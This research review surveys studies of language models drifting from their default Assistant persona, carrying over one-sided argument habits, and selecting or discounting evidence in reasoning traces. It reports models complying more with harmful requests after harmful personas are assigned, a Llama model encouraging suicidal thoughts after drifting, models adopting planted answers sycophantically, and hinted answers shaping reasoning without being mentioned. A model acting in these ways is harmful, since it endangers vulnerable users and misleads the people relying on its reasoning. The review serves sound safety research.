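A model can leave its usual character without any instruction to do so. To measure this, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three openly available models to answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and defined

Assistant Axis = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across the roles

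An answer's position along this direction shows how close the model is to its default character. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant lie near the Assistant's end, while bard, ghost and trickster lie towards the other. A model that moves away from the evaluators might become less careful with evidence. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, though they did test the model's identity and its willingness to cause harm.

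They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. Coding and writing help kept the models close to the Assistant. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI moved them well away from it. Four kinds of message caused the most drift: pressing the model to reflect on its own workings, demanding to know what its experience is like, asking it to write in a particular voice, and confiding emotional distress.

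The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the most recent message, not on where it was before. This suggests that a character picked up from the water article might not last. A practical question about shop sales is the kind of request that keeps a model in its default Assistant role, so it could return the model to that role before the model reads the sales figures.

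The other speaker's manner can also influence a model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did this more with Claude than with their own copies. Other models drew their partners into flattery. Measured by the meaning of the final replies, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. The models argued assigned, opposing sides, so the study did not test drift in free conversation. A model judge scored how the debaters talked rather than whether they treated evidence fairly.

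In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted steadily away from the Assistant and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues also gave a model a role in one message and a harmful request in the next. The further the first answer lay from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since the demon complied more often than the angel even though both lay about equally far from the Assistant.

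To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

**h** ← **h** − **v** × min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

Here **h** is the model's activation, **v** is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. If **v** has length 1, τ is 5 and the current position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2 units of **v** and raises the position to 5. A position above 5 stays as it is. The researchers capped several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

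Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This reduction was measured on 1,100 prompts that deliberately assign a harmful persona, not on conversations that drifted on their own, although capping also made Llama's response in the suicide case safer. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. A model that complied with 70% of them would still comply with nearly 30% after capping.

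Capping the model while it answers the bus lane question would test whether it dismisses the sales figures because it has moved away from the Assistant persona. If it still dismissed them at the same rate, that move would be an unlikely cause. Under the persona selection account, the context could still have selected a more suspicious version of the Assistant.

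## Arguing an assigned side

A user who asks for a defence lawyer's summary or an essay in favour of a policy wants selective evidence, so a model that supplies it is following an instruction. The selectivity becomes style transfer only if it continues after the task is over, on a question where nobody has assigned the model a side. In that case, the model would have picked up the habit from its own earlier output.

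### Legal summaries for different roles

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, measured one-sidedness during the task. They had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 German-language rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half from criminal law and half from private law. Each model summarised each ruling four times. In criminal cases, it wrote once as a judge, once as a prosecutor, once as a defence lawyer and once with no role. In private-law cases, lawyers for the plaintiff and the respondent replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer.

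Other models did the scoring. They listed the facts and the legal reasoning in each ruling, labelled each item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party (the defence or the plaintiff), and checked whether each summary included it. The score was

favourability = share of favourable items included − share of unfavourable items included

If a ruling contains 20 facts that help the defence and 10 that hurt it, a summary with 12 of the first kind and 5 of the second scores 60% − 50% = 10 points. These are the results for criminal cases, with GPT-4o's score first and a DeepSeek model's second:

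| Summary | Facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.7 / 4.8 | −4.4 / −6.1 |
| Judge | 2.6 / 3.0 | −7.1 / −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 / 1.9 | −9.3 / −10.5 |
| Defence lawyer | 1.2 / 4.1 | −2.5 / −3.6 |
| Expert summary from a Swiss law blog | 1.2 / 4.1 | −3.7 / −6.2 |

The defence summaries favoured the defence by only 1 to 2 points more than the prosecution summaries did for facts. They leaned no further towards the defence than the expert summaries, and slightly less than the summaries with no role. For reasoning, the gap between defence and prosecution summaries was about 7 points. The scores varied about as much between combinations of models as between roles. In private law, even the sign of the lawyers' fact scores depended on which model did the scoring. A negative score for reasoning doesn't necessarily mean the summary is slanted, since the prosecution won 57% of the criminal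 cases and a good summary has to explain why.

Three people with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases and saw a much larger difference. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. One likely reason is that the score counts a damaging fact as included even when the summary then rebuts it. The defence prompt asked for such rebuttals, and for arguments and facts that supported the client. On average, o1's defence summaries were about twice as long as its summaries with no role (670 words against 337). Cho and colleagues found that lawyers' summaries generally included fewer facts, so the extra words presumably went into argument.

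Cho and colleagues conclude that the models selected evidence to suit their role even when the prompt asked for balance. But they didn't test the effect of asking for balance, because only some roles' prompts included the request. The prompts told the judge to be impartial and the prosecutor to consider facts on both sides, while the defence lawyer's prompt contained nothing similar. On a separate bias scale from 0 to 10, the prosecutor's summaries scored 0.15 higher than the judge's, and the other lawyers' scored about 0.5 higher than the judge's. The request for balance may have made the prosecutor's summaries less biased, or models may write less partisan text as prosecutors. Running every role with and without the request would distinguish between these explanations.

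Cho and colleagues also warn developers against letting a role carry over silently from one task to the next. They did not test whether this happens, since each run ended with the summary.

### Ratings after a one-sided essay

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked at what happens after a model argues an assigned side. They borrowed induced compliance, a procedure from psychology in which people argue for a position they don't hold. People often move towards that position afterwards, and the shift is stronger, or appears only, when they believe they chose to make the argument. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about having acted against their own view and change the view to relieve the discomfort.

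In the first study, GPT-4o wrote an essay of about 600 words in each of 150 conversations. Fifty essays presented Vladimir Putin as a good leader, fifty presented him as a bad one, and fifty were about the normal distribution. The researchers then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it shouldn't base its answers on the essay. They asked for its "true perceptions", drawn from its broad knowledge. The model rated Putin's overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision on seven-point scales. The researchers asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that the four answers couldn't influence one another, but every copy still contained the essay.

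Lehr and colleagues combined the ratings and measured them in standard deviations from the overall average. The result was 1.04 after an essay for Putin, 0.00 after the neutral essay and −1.03 after an essay against him.

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions, and varied whether the model appeared to have a choice. In one version, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose" which kind of essay to write, but that they needed more of one kind. In the other, they demanded a particular essay and added, for example, "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

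| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the essays for and against Putin was 1.76 when the model had no choice and 2.32 when it appeared to have one, so about three quarters of the larger gap was there without a choice. Apparent choice made more difference after favourable essays (0.40) than after hostile ones (0.17).

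Lehr and colleagues describe these effects as enormous by human standards. They measured them with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within a group. The two essays differed by a *d* of 3.2 without a choice and 4.2 with one. In an experiment on people, the spread includes differences between individuals, but here it comes from repeated runs of one model. Those runs tend to be similar, so a modest shift on the seven-point scale can produce a very large *d*.

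GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay's position even after the researchers told it to set the essay aside, so the one-sidedness outlasted the request. But the ratings are stated opinions about the essay's subject, and the model had no new evidence to weigh.

### Dissonance or simple consistency?

Lehr and colleagues accept that having the essay in the context could explain part of the shift, since favourable text tends to lead to more favourable text. They argue that this can't explain the effect of choice, because the essay should have the same influence however the model came to write it. They infer that GPT-4o has something that works like a human sense of self, but they don't claim that it is conscious. For publication, they changed "cognitive consistency" in the preprint's title to "cognitive dissonance".

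Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reply that the context is not a rival explanation, because everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context, which includes the words offering a choice. They also repeated the first study in three ways, with the model writing the essay in some runs and the user supplying it in others. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay every time. So reading the argument is enough to shift a model's ratings, even when the model didn't write it.

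Cummins and colleagues did not retest the effect of choice. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they offer new data against the critics' evidence.

The effect of choice may have a simpler explanation. An essay reveals more about what the assistant thinks if the assistant apparently chose to write it than if the user insisted on it, so a model that continues the conversation consistently would rate Putin higher after praise it seemed to have chosen to write. The persona selection account makes a similar prediction. The simpler explanation requires the model to track what its earlier text implies about the speaker, but not to feel discomfort.

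The effect of choice could also come partly from the wording of the two prompts, since only one of them is insistent. Differences in the essays are a less likely cause. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how favourable they were to him, and controlling for these ratings barely reduced the effect.

An experiment with moral dilemmas gives some support to the consistency explanation. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to answer 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with an answer the model had not favoured, and attributed that answer to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer this answer 91% of the time when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when attributed to the user, and 17% when attributed to another AI.

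On a subset of dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted a planted answer 81% of the time when told "Note that your previous answer was X". Dropping "your" cut the rate to 13%, and dropping "Note that" cut it to 24%. This is compatible with the result of Cummins and colleagues, because their essays supplied hundreds of words of argument, which could move the ratings whoever wrote them, while the planted answers came with no argument.

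The effect was much weaker in newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted the supposed earlier answer 12% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 19% and Qwen-3.7-Max 42%. Lehr and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, so their essay effect may also be smaller in current models.

Wang and Koch also tested whether models kept the adopted answers after seeing an argument for their original views. GPT-4o kept 26% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 47%, and the small Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. These figures are hard to compare because they include only the dilemmas where the model had adopted the planted answer, which newer models seldom did. The prompt also repeated the planted answer alongside the argument against it, so a model that kept the answer may have been responding to the reminder.

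Models are trained on descriptions of classic psychology experiments, and may reproduce the famous result when they recognise one. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which people often repeat a group's obviously wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, but never when the prompt presented the same task without the name. In some of its conforming answers, the model stated the correct answer before giving the group's. Two Llama models hardly conformed with either prompt.

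Bose did not test induced compliance. Although the prompts about Putin did not name an experiment, they mentioned a study and closely followed the "freely choose" wording that psychologists use with people. Researchers could check whether recognizing the experiment affects a model's answers by offering the choice in unfamiliar words and replacing Putin with an invented mayor whose record they supply. If that record were equally good and bad, they would also know what a fair rating is.

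### Debaters who both expect to win

In a debate, unlike in an essay, a model has to read the best case for the other side, which ought to make it less certain. For *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten models on six policy motions. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. Both sides wrote at the same time, so neither could see the other's speech for the current round. After each speech, the model privately estimated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100.

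Prasad and Nguyen then repeated the debates with each model facing a copy of itself. In one version, they told the models that each had exactly a 50% chance of winning. In another, each side could see the other's estimates.

| Debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
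| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, estimates public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies, told the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

Only one side can win each debate, so 60 debates with 120 debaters produce 60 winners, but an average confidence of 83.3% amounts to expecting 100. In a single debate, two reasonable debaters might both put their chances somewhat above 50%, since each knows its own latest speech but not the other's. Over all the debates, though, their average confidence should be 50%.

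This argument doesn't depend on knowing who won, which matters because the AI judges often disagreed. They also gave the side opposing the motion about 70% of the wins. A well-informed debater might therefore start by putting its chance of winning at 70% when opposing the motion and 30% when supporting it, and the average would still be 50%.

It is less clear that arguing a side caused the excess confidence. Models are often overconfident on factual questions too. Prasad and Nguyen point out that an average of 73% is close to what people mean by "probably", so the models may favour such numbers. College debaters in an earlier study put their own chances of winning at 65% on average. The models also gave their first estimates after writing their opening speeches, so the experiment can't show how confident they were before they started arguing.

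The rise in confidence over the three rounds looks more like an effect of advocacy, because each round adds another speech for the model's own side. Even the models told that their chances were equal became about 7 points more confident. About 2 of those points may come from two of the ten models returning to 50% after starting at 36% and 43%, rather than from advocacy.

When models were prompted to consider why their opponent could win, their confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. This is consistent with their having been searching mainly for reasons in their own favour, as Kunda describes in people. But the models could also have taken the prompt as a hint to give a lower number.

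Neutral readers would help separate the effect of advocacy from general overconfidence. After each round, two fresh copies of the model would each read what one of the debaters had seen and estimate that debater's chance of winning. If models tend to give high numbers, the two estimates would add up to more than 100%, even though neither copy had a side. A second pair of copies would each be assigned a side but read speeches that a teammate had written. Comparing their estimates with the neutral copies' estimates would show the effect of having a side, and comparing them with the debaters' estimates would show the effect of having argued for it.

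If the neutral copies averaged 59%, the teammates 68% and the debaters 83% (invented numbers), general overconfidence would account for 9 points above 50%, having a side for another 9, and having argued for 15. These estimates would still only measure the model's view of its chances in the debate. A lawyer may expect to win a case she thinks is weak, so the experimenter should also ask the model whether the motion is right.

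### Changed answers after debate and persuasion

Geng and colleagues measured opinions on the question itself, before and after a conversation. Besides the reading experiments, they had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 discuss 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, with three runs of each. In the debates, two models argued opposing sides by any means they liked. In the persuasion experiments, one model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds with one of five techniques:

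- Information: giving relevant facts.
- Norms: appealing to what other people do or approve of.
- Values: showing that a position fits certain values.
- Empathy: encouraging the listener to take someone else's perspective.
- Elite cues: citing support from high-status people.

As with reading, the researchers tested actions as well as answers. The table gives the share of each that changed and, for persuasion, the range across the five techniques.

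| Model | Answers, debate | Answers, persuasion | Actions, debate | Actions, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 60.8–72.7% | 40.6% | 40.0–43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 15.1–29.3% | 40.0% | 36.7–43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 22.8–24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4–26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8–42.2% | 23.9% | 20.0–27.2% |

The information technique changed the most answers in GPT-5, and the empathy technique changed the most in Claude. But the values technique moved GPT-5 further than information did, by an average of 35.6 points compared with 29.4 on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement.

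For these two models, the technique had a statistically significant effect on stated answers (*p* = 0.004) but not on actions (*p* = 0.98). The persuader's manner may affect what a model says more than what it does. Or many of the changed actions may have been ordinary variation between runs, as they may have been after reading. But Geng and colleagues found that more actions changed as conversations grew from two rounds to ten, so variation between runs can't explain all the changes.

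The persuasion experiments measured the listener, so they don't show how arguing a side affects the model that argues it. The debates did measure models that had argued, but each model may have been defending its original answer. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that one model accepted and the other refused, and expected the models to disagree on the dilemmas too. If so, a model that changed its answer was persuaded by its opponent rather than by its own arguments. A model with an advocate's habit of dismissing opposing arguments would have changed its answer less often.

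GPT-5 changed more than half its answers after debating, while the debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment grew steadily more confident. The models and topics were different, but the results are compatible anyway, because a model can rate itself likely to win an argument and still give a different answer afterward. For the safety requests, a changed answer means that the model became more or less willing to help, which may have more to do with its safeguards than with how it weighed the arguments.

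### Testing for an advocate's habit

An experimenter looking for a lasting habit would have to follow the assigned argument with a new question on which the model has no side. Suppose a model writes an essay arguing that a town should close its library. The user then says the assignment is over, asks whether a bus lane in another town hurt trade, and supplies a balanced set of twelve shop records. In other runs, the model first writes an essay for keeping the library, a balanced essay on the same question, or a history of a canal.

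A carried-over tone would produce different results from a habit of arguing one side. If the hostile tone of the essay about closing the library carries over, the model should blame the bus lane more often after that essay than after the one defending the library. If the model has picked up the habit of arguing one side, it should cite records selectively after either essay, whatever it concludes about the bus lane. The score for selective citation, where 0 is even-handed, might average 0.4 after both one-sided essays and 0.1 after the balanced one. The user would then give the model reliable sales figures that count against its answer, to test whether it also dismisses evidence more readily after a one-sided essay.

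The essays about Putin couldn't reveal this difference because the later questions were also about him. A model would change its ratings of Putin if it were only keeping its opinions consistent, or adjusting its answers to please a user who seemed to like him. Neither would give it a reason to treat shop records differently.

Three more variations would help to identify the cause. The first puts the same library essay in the user's message. If the model becomes equally selective, reading a one-sided argument is enough to produce the habit. The second leaves out the statement that the assignment is over. If selective citation appears only in that version, the model was probably still following the instruction to argue a side. The third gives the model an apparent choice of which side to argue. If choice strengthened the habit as well as the opinion, the effect that Lehr and colleagues found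 would extend beyond opinions.

Without the essay or any saved notes in its context, the model would answer exactly as if it had never written the essay, so removing the essay would not be a useful test of whether the habit lasts. The habit can continue after the request is finished only if the essay stays in the context or the model writes the habit into a memory that later conversations load. Researchers could test the effect of memory, as in the memory experiments with Claude models, by letting the model save a note after the library essay and asking about the bus lane in a new session.

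## How the reasoning trace selects and discounts evidence

A model that has picked up an author's way of arguing should use it while working out its next answer, and many models write that work down in a reasoning trace. In the bus lane case, a slant could enter when the model chooses which records to request, recalls what it knows about bus lanes and shops, or judges how much the sales figures count. Researchers have studied all three steps, but mostly without asking whether anything in the context caused the slant.

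### Seeking evidence in the 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them these fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. People tend to settle on a narrower rule, such as even numbers rising by two, and then propose only sets that fit it. Six of the 29 were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 found it in the end.

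Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models the same kind of task. Each game began with a set that fitted a hidden rule. The model then alternated between stating its current guess and proposing a new set, for 45 rounds. In one sample game, the starting set is 12, −36, −36, the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even, and the model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It could then propose any of these sets:

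| Proposed set | Fits the guess? | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 4 | Yes | Yes | The guess survives, and so does the true rule |
| 2, 4, 6 | No | Yes | The guess is wrong |
| 3, 5, 5 | Yes | No | The guess is wrong |

In the sample game the model proposed 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, heard "yes" both times and kept its wrong guess.

Following Wason, Jhaveri and colleagues divided the number of proposed sets that break the current guess by the number that fit it. They treat a low ratio as confirmation bias. But a set that fits the guess, such as 3, 5, 5, can still refute it by failing the hidden rule. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha raised this objection to Wason's study in 1987. The objection doesn't apply when the hidden rule is broader than the guess, because every set that fits the guess then fits the rule too. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their rules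 are generally broad. Some aren't, such as the rule that all three numbers are cubes, so the ratio probably overstates the bias somewhat.

The 11 model configurations had ratios between 0.14 and 0.72, meaning that between 12% and 42% of their proposals broke the current guess. Configurations with higher ratios tended to solve more games. But in all three Qwen3 models that ran with and without a reasoning trace, the trace lowered the ratio while increasing the number of games solved. In the largest, the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14 and the share of games solved rose from 33% to 41%. The trace must have helped in some other way, perhaps by generating more candidate rules.

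Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick a feature of an example and test a set that is opposite in that respect. "Dual goal" names the sets that fit the rule DAX and the others MED, and asks for both rules. These are averages of the published results for each model:

| Prompt | Ratio, with trace | Solved, with trace | Ratio, no trace | Solved, no trace |
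|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.30 | 42% | 0.44 | 19% |
| Think in opposites | 0.46 | 55% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Dual goal | 0.65 | 57% | 0.46 | 13% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, matches only the models that write a trace. Without one, the dual goal made matters worse.

Thinking in opposites is an explicit instruction, so a model that tests more opposites is following it. The dual-goal prompt is more interesting because it contains no advice about what to test. Describing the goal differently doubled the ratio in models with a trace. A text can therefore change which evidence a model seeks without stating a rule for seeking it, although this prompt described a task and didn't argue for anything.

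A habit of seeking evidence can also carry over to other subjects, at least through training. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on proposals it had written when instructed to think in opposites, then removed the instruction. The model got better at working out which objects switch on a machine, a task it had not been trained on. On a 2025 mathematics competition, with up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems, compared with 33% for the original model. The 32-billion-parameter version's gains in mathematics were too small to distinguish from chance.

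### Recalling evidence for a false claim

A model with nothing to look up depends on what it can recall. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether a question that takes a falsehood for granted affects what a model comes up with. They collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, and put each one to the models in five ways. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile. (It lies to the west.)

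- Level 0: the user asks the model to check whether the Sphinx lies east of the Nile.
- Level 1: the user has heard that it does and asks to hear more.
- Level 2: the user calls this widely accepted and asks for further evidence.
- Level 3: the user mentions credible sources and asks for help with an article confirming it.
- Level 4: the user demands a comprehensive report confirming it.

The table gives the share of false claims that each model rejected with its reasoning switched on.

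| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79% | 69% | 63% | 50% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80% | 71% | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79% | 71% | 68% | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79% | 71% | 67% | 61% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 78% | 75% | 68% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 79% | 76% | 70% | 59% |

Stronger wording moved the models towards agreeing with a claim, whether or not it was true. At level 4 they left between 37% and 70% of false claims unchallenged, counting answers that took no side. They also agreed more often with true claims as the wording grew stronger. Qwen 3 32B's agreement, for instance, rose from 67% to 87%.

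Much of this change probably comes from the models doing what the user asks. From level 2 upwards, the user asks for supporting material, much as the defence lawyer did in the experiment with Swiss legal summaries. At level 1 the user makes no such request, but the models still rejected false claims 5 to 10 percentage points less often than at level 0. That gap is hard to attribute entirely to the presupposition, because the user invites the model to check the claim at level 0 but not at level 1.

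To see how the failures happened, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers supporting false claims, and the traces behind them, taking 30 each from GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B at each of levels 1 to 4. In 57% of cases, the trace contained doubt before the model went on to agree. In 82% of those cases, the model made small errors while assembling supporting evidence and based its later steps on those errors. In 43% of all 240 traces, the model selected helpful facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the facts. About 12% of the 240 contained invented evidence, nearly always at levels 3 and 4.

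This looks much like Kunda's description of people searching their memory for reasons to believe what they want to believe. But Sathyanathan and colleagues read only failures, where the model supported a false claim. Traces that end in a correct rejection may express doubt just as often, and traces for true claims may be just as selective. None of the 240 answers shows a model adopting a style of argument while rejecting a claim, because the user supplied a claim rather than a way of arguing, and the model supported that claim every time.

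### Weighing evidence against an existing view

A model may have all the relevant evidence in front of it and still give too little weight to the part it dislikes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for this in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first had each model answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and treated the probabilities it gave to the *n* options as its prior belief. They measured the strength of that belief by its entropy:

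entropy = −(1 / log *n*) × Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The uncertainty score is 1 when the model gives every option the same probability and close to 0 when it is nearly certain of one option. The model then wrote out its reasoning and answered again. Wan and colleagues separately analysed how the model wrote its reasoning and how it turned that reasoning into an answer.

Belief seemed to matter at both stages. In the main case, Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, the reasoning was shorter when the model's prior belief was strong, and it explained the favoured option and did less to rule out the others. It also supported the model's original answer more often. At the second stage, the final answer depended less on the quality of the reasoning when the prior belief was strong.

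Two of the models, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B, then each received reasoning written by the other that supported a different answer from its own. On the common-sense questions, Mistral-7B accepted the other model's conclusion 83% of the time when its own belief was weak and 51% when it was strong. In the other three comparisons, models also accepted the conclusion more often when their own belief was weak, but at lower rates overall.

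Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a fair reasoner would also behave this way. Suppose an argument multiplies the odds of the rival answer by four. If the model started at odds of 9 to 1 for its own answer, it should end at 9 to 4 and keep it. If it started at 3 to 2, it should end at 3 to 8 and switch. Refusing to switch is a bias only if the starting confidence was unjustified or the model discounted the argument, and correlations like these can't show either.

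He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use a standard that doesn't require knowing how strong each argument is. A reasoner who expects to become more confident after thinking should already be more confident now. Over many questions, then, the starting belief should not predict the direction of the change. They fit the line

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant

and use the slope *M* as the score. If *M* is 0.1, a model that starts at 80% will move 6 points further upwards, on average, than one that starts at 20%. A positive slope means that the model tends to reason its way further into whatever it thought at the start.

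The test covered forecasting questions, disputed opinions from an online forum and decisions on academic papers. A second model read the traces and scored the belief at the start and the end. Positive slopes were widespread across models and subjects, whether the system prompt told the model to keep to its first view, to challenge it, or neither. A positive slope might not reflect faulty reasoning if models begin too cautiously, since good reasoning would then make them more confident. But on questions with known outcomes, larger slopes went with less accurate forecasts, contrary to that explanation.

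### Unequal updating in DERELAB

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses logic puzzles whose answers are computed by a program, so the right answer is known. The puzzles involve general rules with exceptions and use invented words, so the models can't answer from memory. For example, a model told that tools are generally made of titanium and that a Zibber is a tool should say that the Zibber is made of titanium. If it then learns that the Zibber is an exception, it should withdraw that answer.

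The measure covers turns where the model has just answered "yes":

bias gap = accuracy after supporting updates − accuracy after defeating updates

These results are for puzzles about default rules like the one above. The last column gives the gap for a second set of puzzles, which are about inherited properties.

| Model | Correct after support | Correct after defeat | Gap | Gap, inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
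| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.548 | 0.364 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.088 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 | 0.065 |

A model can show a large gap without favouring evidence that agrees with its answer. If it has said "yes" and repeats that answer regardless of the evidence, it would score 100% after support and 0% after defeat. A model that always said "yes" would get the same scores. Cases where the model had said "no" and the evidence then favoured "yes" would help separate these explanations, but Sadhu and colleagues left them out of the bias analysis.

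The researchers also asked the models, after each update, whether it had strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the defeating updates as weakening but gave the right answer to the puzzle after only 20% of them. In two other models, accurate labelling depended partly on answering the puzzle first. When the labelling question came first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on defeating updates fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's from 80% to 41%. GPT-5-mini was not among the six models retested this way, so these results leave open whether it understood the evidence but did not use it.

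Extended thinking almost closed Qwen3-32B's gap between accuracy after supporting updates and accuracy after defeating ones. Most of the change came from higher accuracy after defeating updates, though accuracy after supporting updates also fell by nearly 10 points. But GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, had as large a gap on the default puzzles as Qwen3-32B did without thinking. A reasoning trace evidently allows a model to revise its conclusion but doesn't guarantee that it will.

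Qwen3-32B appears in the studies of seeking, recall and weighing, which allows a rough comparison of what its trace does at each step.

| Step | Measure | No trace | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Proposals that break the guess, per proposal that fits it | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Recall | False claims rejected, averaged over the five levels | 60% | 66% |
| Weighing | Bias gap on default puzzles | 0.670 | 0.008 |

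By these measures, reasoning at length made the model fairer in weighing evidence and slightly better at rejecting falsehoods, but more one-sided in choosing what to test. The tasks have little in common, so this is only weak evidence that a model's habits with evidence can change separately. If they can, a change in one habit would not by itself show a new epistemic style.

### Detecting a slant before and after the trace

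The slant is easy to see in some of the traces behind the false-claim answers, but it may be much harder to see when the model doesn't mention what influenced it. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared answers to the same question with and without a hint, and tested whether this influence can be detected from the model's internal activations.

They used three kinds of hint: a remark that an expert favours an option, an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, and an answer hidden in a data tag. Comparing the two answers gives each hinted response a label:

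- Motivated: the model switched to the hinted option.
- Resistant: the model kept its own answer, which differed from the hint.
- Aligned: the model chose the hinted option with and without the hint.

Other outcomes were uncommon. The models seldom switched to an option the hint hadn't named, so ordinary instability in their answers can explain only a small part of the switching. Placing the hinted answer in the model's own earlier turn caused the most switches, which fits other evidence that models are especially likely to stay consistent with what they appear to have said.

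The researchers trained probes on the activations of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, taken just before the model began its reasoning trace and again at the end. They excluded traces that mentioned an expert's remark or a data tag. They report accuracy as the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen other case, so guessing would give 50%. Before the trace began, accuracy was between 65% and 82%.

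For comparison, GPT-5-nano read the prompt, the finished trace and the answer, and judged whether the model would have chosen differently without the hint. This comparison covered only responses that ended on the hinted option, so the task was to tell motivated responses from aligned ones. The early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano. The probes at the end of the trace did clearly better for the Qwen and Gemma models but only slightly better for Llama.

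In this comparison, a case is motivated if the hint differs from the answer the model would have given without it, and aligned if the two match. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting which option the model initially favoured, without detecting slanted reasoning. The test that included resistant cases is harder because the probe also had to predict whether the model would follow the hint, but even there it might rely on how unsure the model was.

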